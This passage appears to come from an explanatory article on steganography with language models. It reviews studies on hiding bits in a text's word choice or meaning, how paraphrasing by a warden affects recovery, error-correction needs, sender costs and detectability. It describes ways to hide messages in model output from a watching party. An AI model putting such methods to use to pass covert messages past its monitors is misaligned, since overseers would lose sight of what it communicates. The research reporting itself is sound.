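The researchers hid three-bit messages in 12 texts with this scheme. Recovery remained good when they shuffled groups of words in up to 20% of the text, but fell quickly once synonyms or paraphrases affected more than 5%. The scheme's security is also doubtful, because Perry and colleagues base their proof on an earlier watermark of the same type, and Golowich and Moitra write that such watermarks noticeably bias the output by making certain token sequences more likely.

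The second scheme hides the secret message in the meaning of the text. It uses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The scheme divides the possible lists into two regions, labelled 0 and 1. To send a bit, the sender has a language model generate possible next messages until one falls in the region for that bit, then sends it. The receiver only has to check which region the message falls in.

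A paraphrase changes the wording but shifts the numbers only a little, so the bit usually survives unless the text was close to the border. When Perry and colleagues had a model paraphrase 1,000 possible replies to the same opening, 87.6% stayed on the same side of a randomly chosen border. With a border fitted to a particular kind of writing, such as company emails, 91.6% did. For 1,000 long messages in a continuous conversation, the figures fell to 77.1% with the random border and 83.8% with the fitted one. For shorter messages, they were 93% and 95% to 97%, respectively.

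In the full test, the receiver recovered every three-bit message from 20 texts after paraphrasing. But the strongest attack had only a 50% chance of rewriting each piece of text, so a warden who rewrote everything would cause more errors.

Those errors would stay isolated, so ordinary error correction works. If 91.6% of bits survive, a rewritten 128-bit message has about 11 wrong bits. Even an ideal code would need about 220 pieces of text, each carrying one bit, to correct them. Perry and colleagues say that this scheme needs about a hundredth as many tokens per bit as the word-choice scheme. If that ratio holds for the 8,000-token example, each piece takes about 27 tokens and the whole message takes nearly 6,000.

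The rate is low because a paraphrase erases the sender's choice of wording, so only the choice of meaning can carry the message. Putting *h* bits in each piece of text would take about 2ʰ attempts to find a suitable one. It would also divide the possible meanings into more regions, making a paraphrase more likely to cross into a region that encodes different bits. Sometimes nearly every sensible reply encodes the same bit. If that bit is the wrong one, Perry and colleagues stop after spending 10 cents, send it anyway, and rely on the error-correcting code to repair it.

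The tests did not include translation. A bit could survive translation if the embedding model gave a sentence and its translation similar numbers, but that would depend on the model and the languages.

The security proof for this scheme assumes that half of all likely messages fall on each side of the border, in which case the sender needs two attempts per bit on average. The sender needed 2.03 with the fitted border but 2.82 with the random one, which is what a split of about 77% to 23% would produce. Because the sender uses both sides equally often, a warden who knew the border could notice too many messages on the smaller side, even if the hidden message were encrypted.

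### Destroying a message without finding it

Perfect security prevents a warden from telling which texts contain messages, but the warden can still destroy the messages by altering every text. *SparSamp* preserves the model's probabilities, but in Cao and colleagues' tests its receiver recovered no messages after changes to at most 10% of the tokens. A method that survives edits can still be detected, as the uneven border between meanings shows.

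Perry and colleagues measured only the sender's costs. With OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, hiding one byte in a text's meaning cost 0.7 cents using the random border. Using the fitted border, it cost 0.35 cents when the attempt succeeded, but 0.85 cents on average when failures were included. A 128-bit message would therefore cost between 11 and 14 cents before error correction. The sender needs two or three model queries for each bit, whereas a warden could paraphrase each piece of text with one query. At the same prices, destroying a message should be cheaper than writing it, but the warden would also have to pay to rewrite all the innocent texts on the channel.

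Golowich and Moitra describe the known attacks for removing watermarks as relatively resource-intensive, because the attacks call a language model repeatedly or need a separate judge of quality. But the two researchers consider it easy to replace 5% of the words with synonyms, which is enough to defeat the coders that have no protection against edits.

Perry and colleagues also argue that a government that visibly distorts everyone's messages risks losing public trust and provoking protests. Qi and colleagues add that email providers and social networks have a business interest in leaving users' texts alone. Both studies therefore assume a warden who makes limited changes or preserves the meaning. Wartime postal censors went further by deleting whole sentences, which can destroy even a message hidden in the text's meaning.
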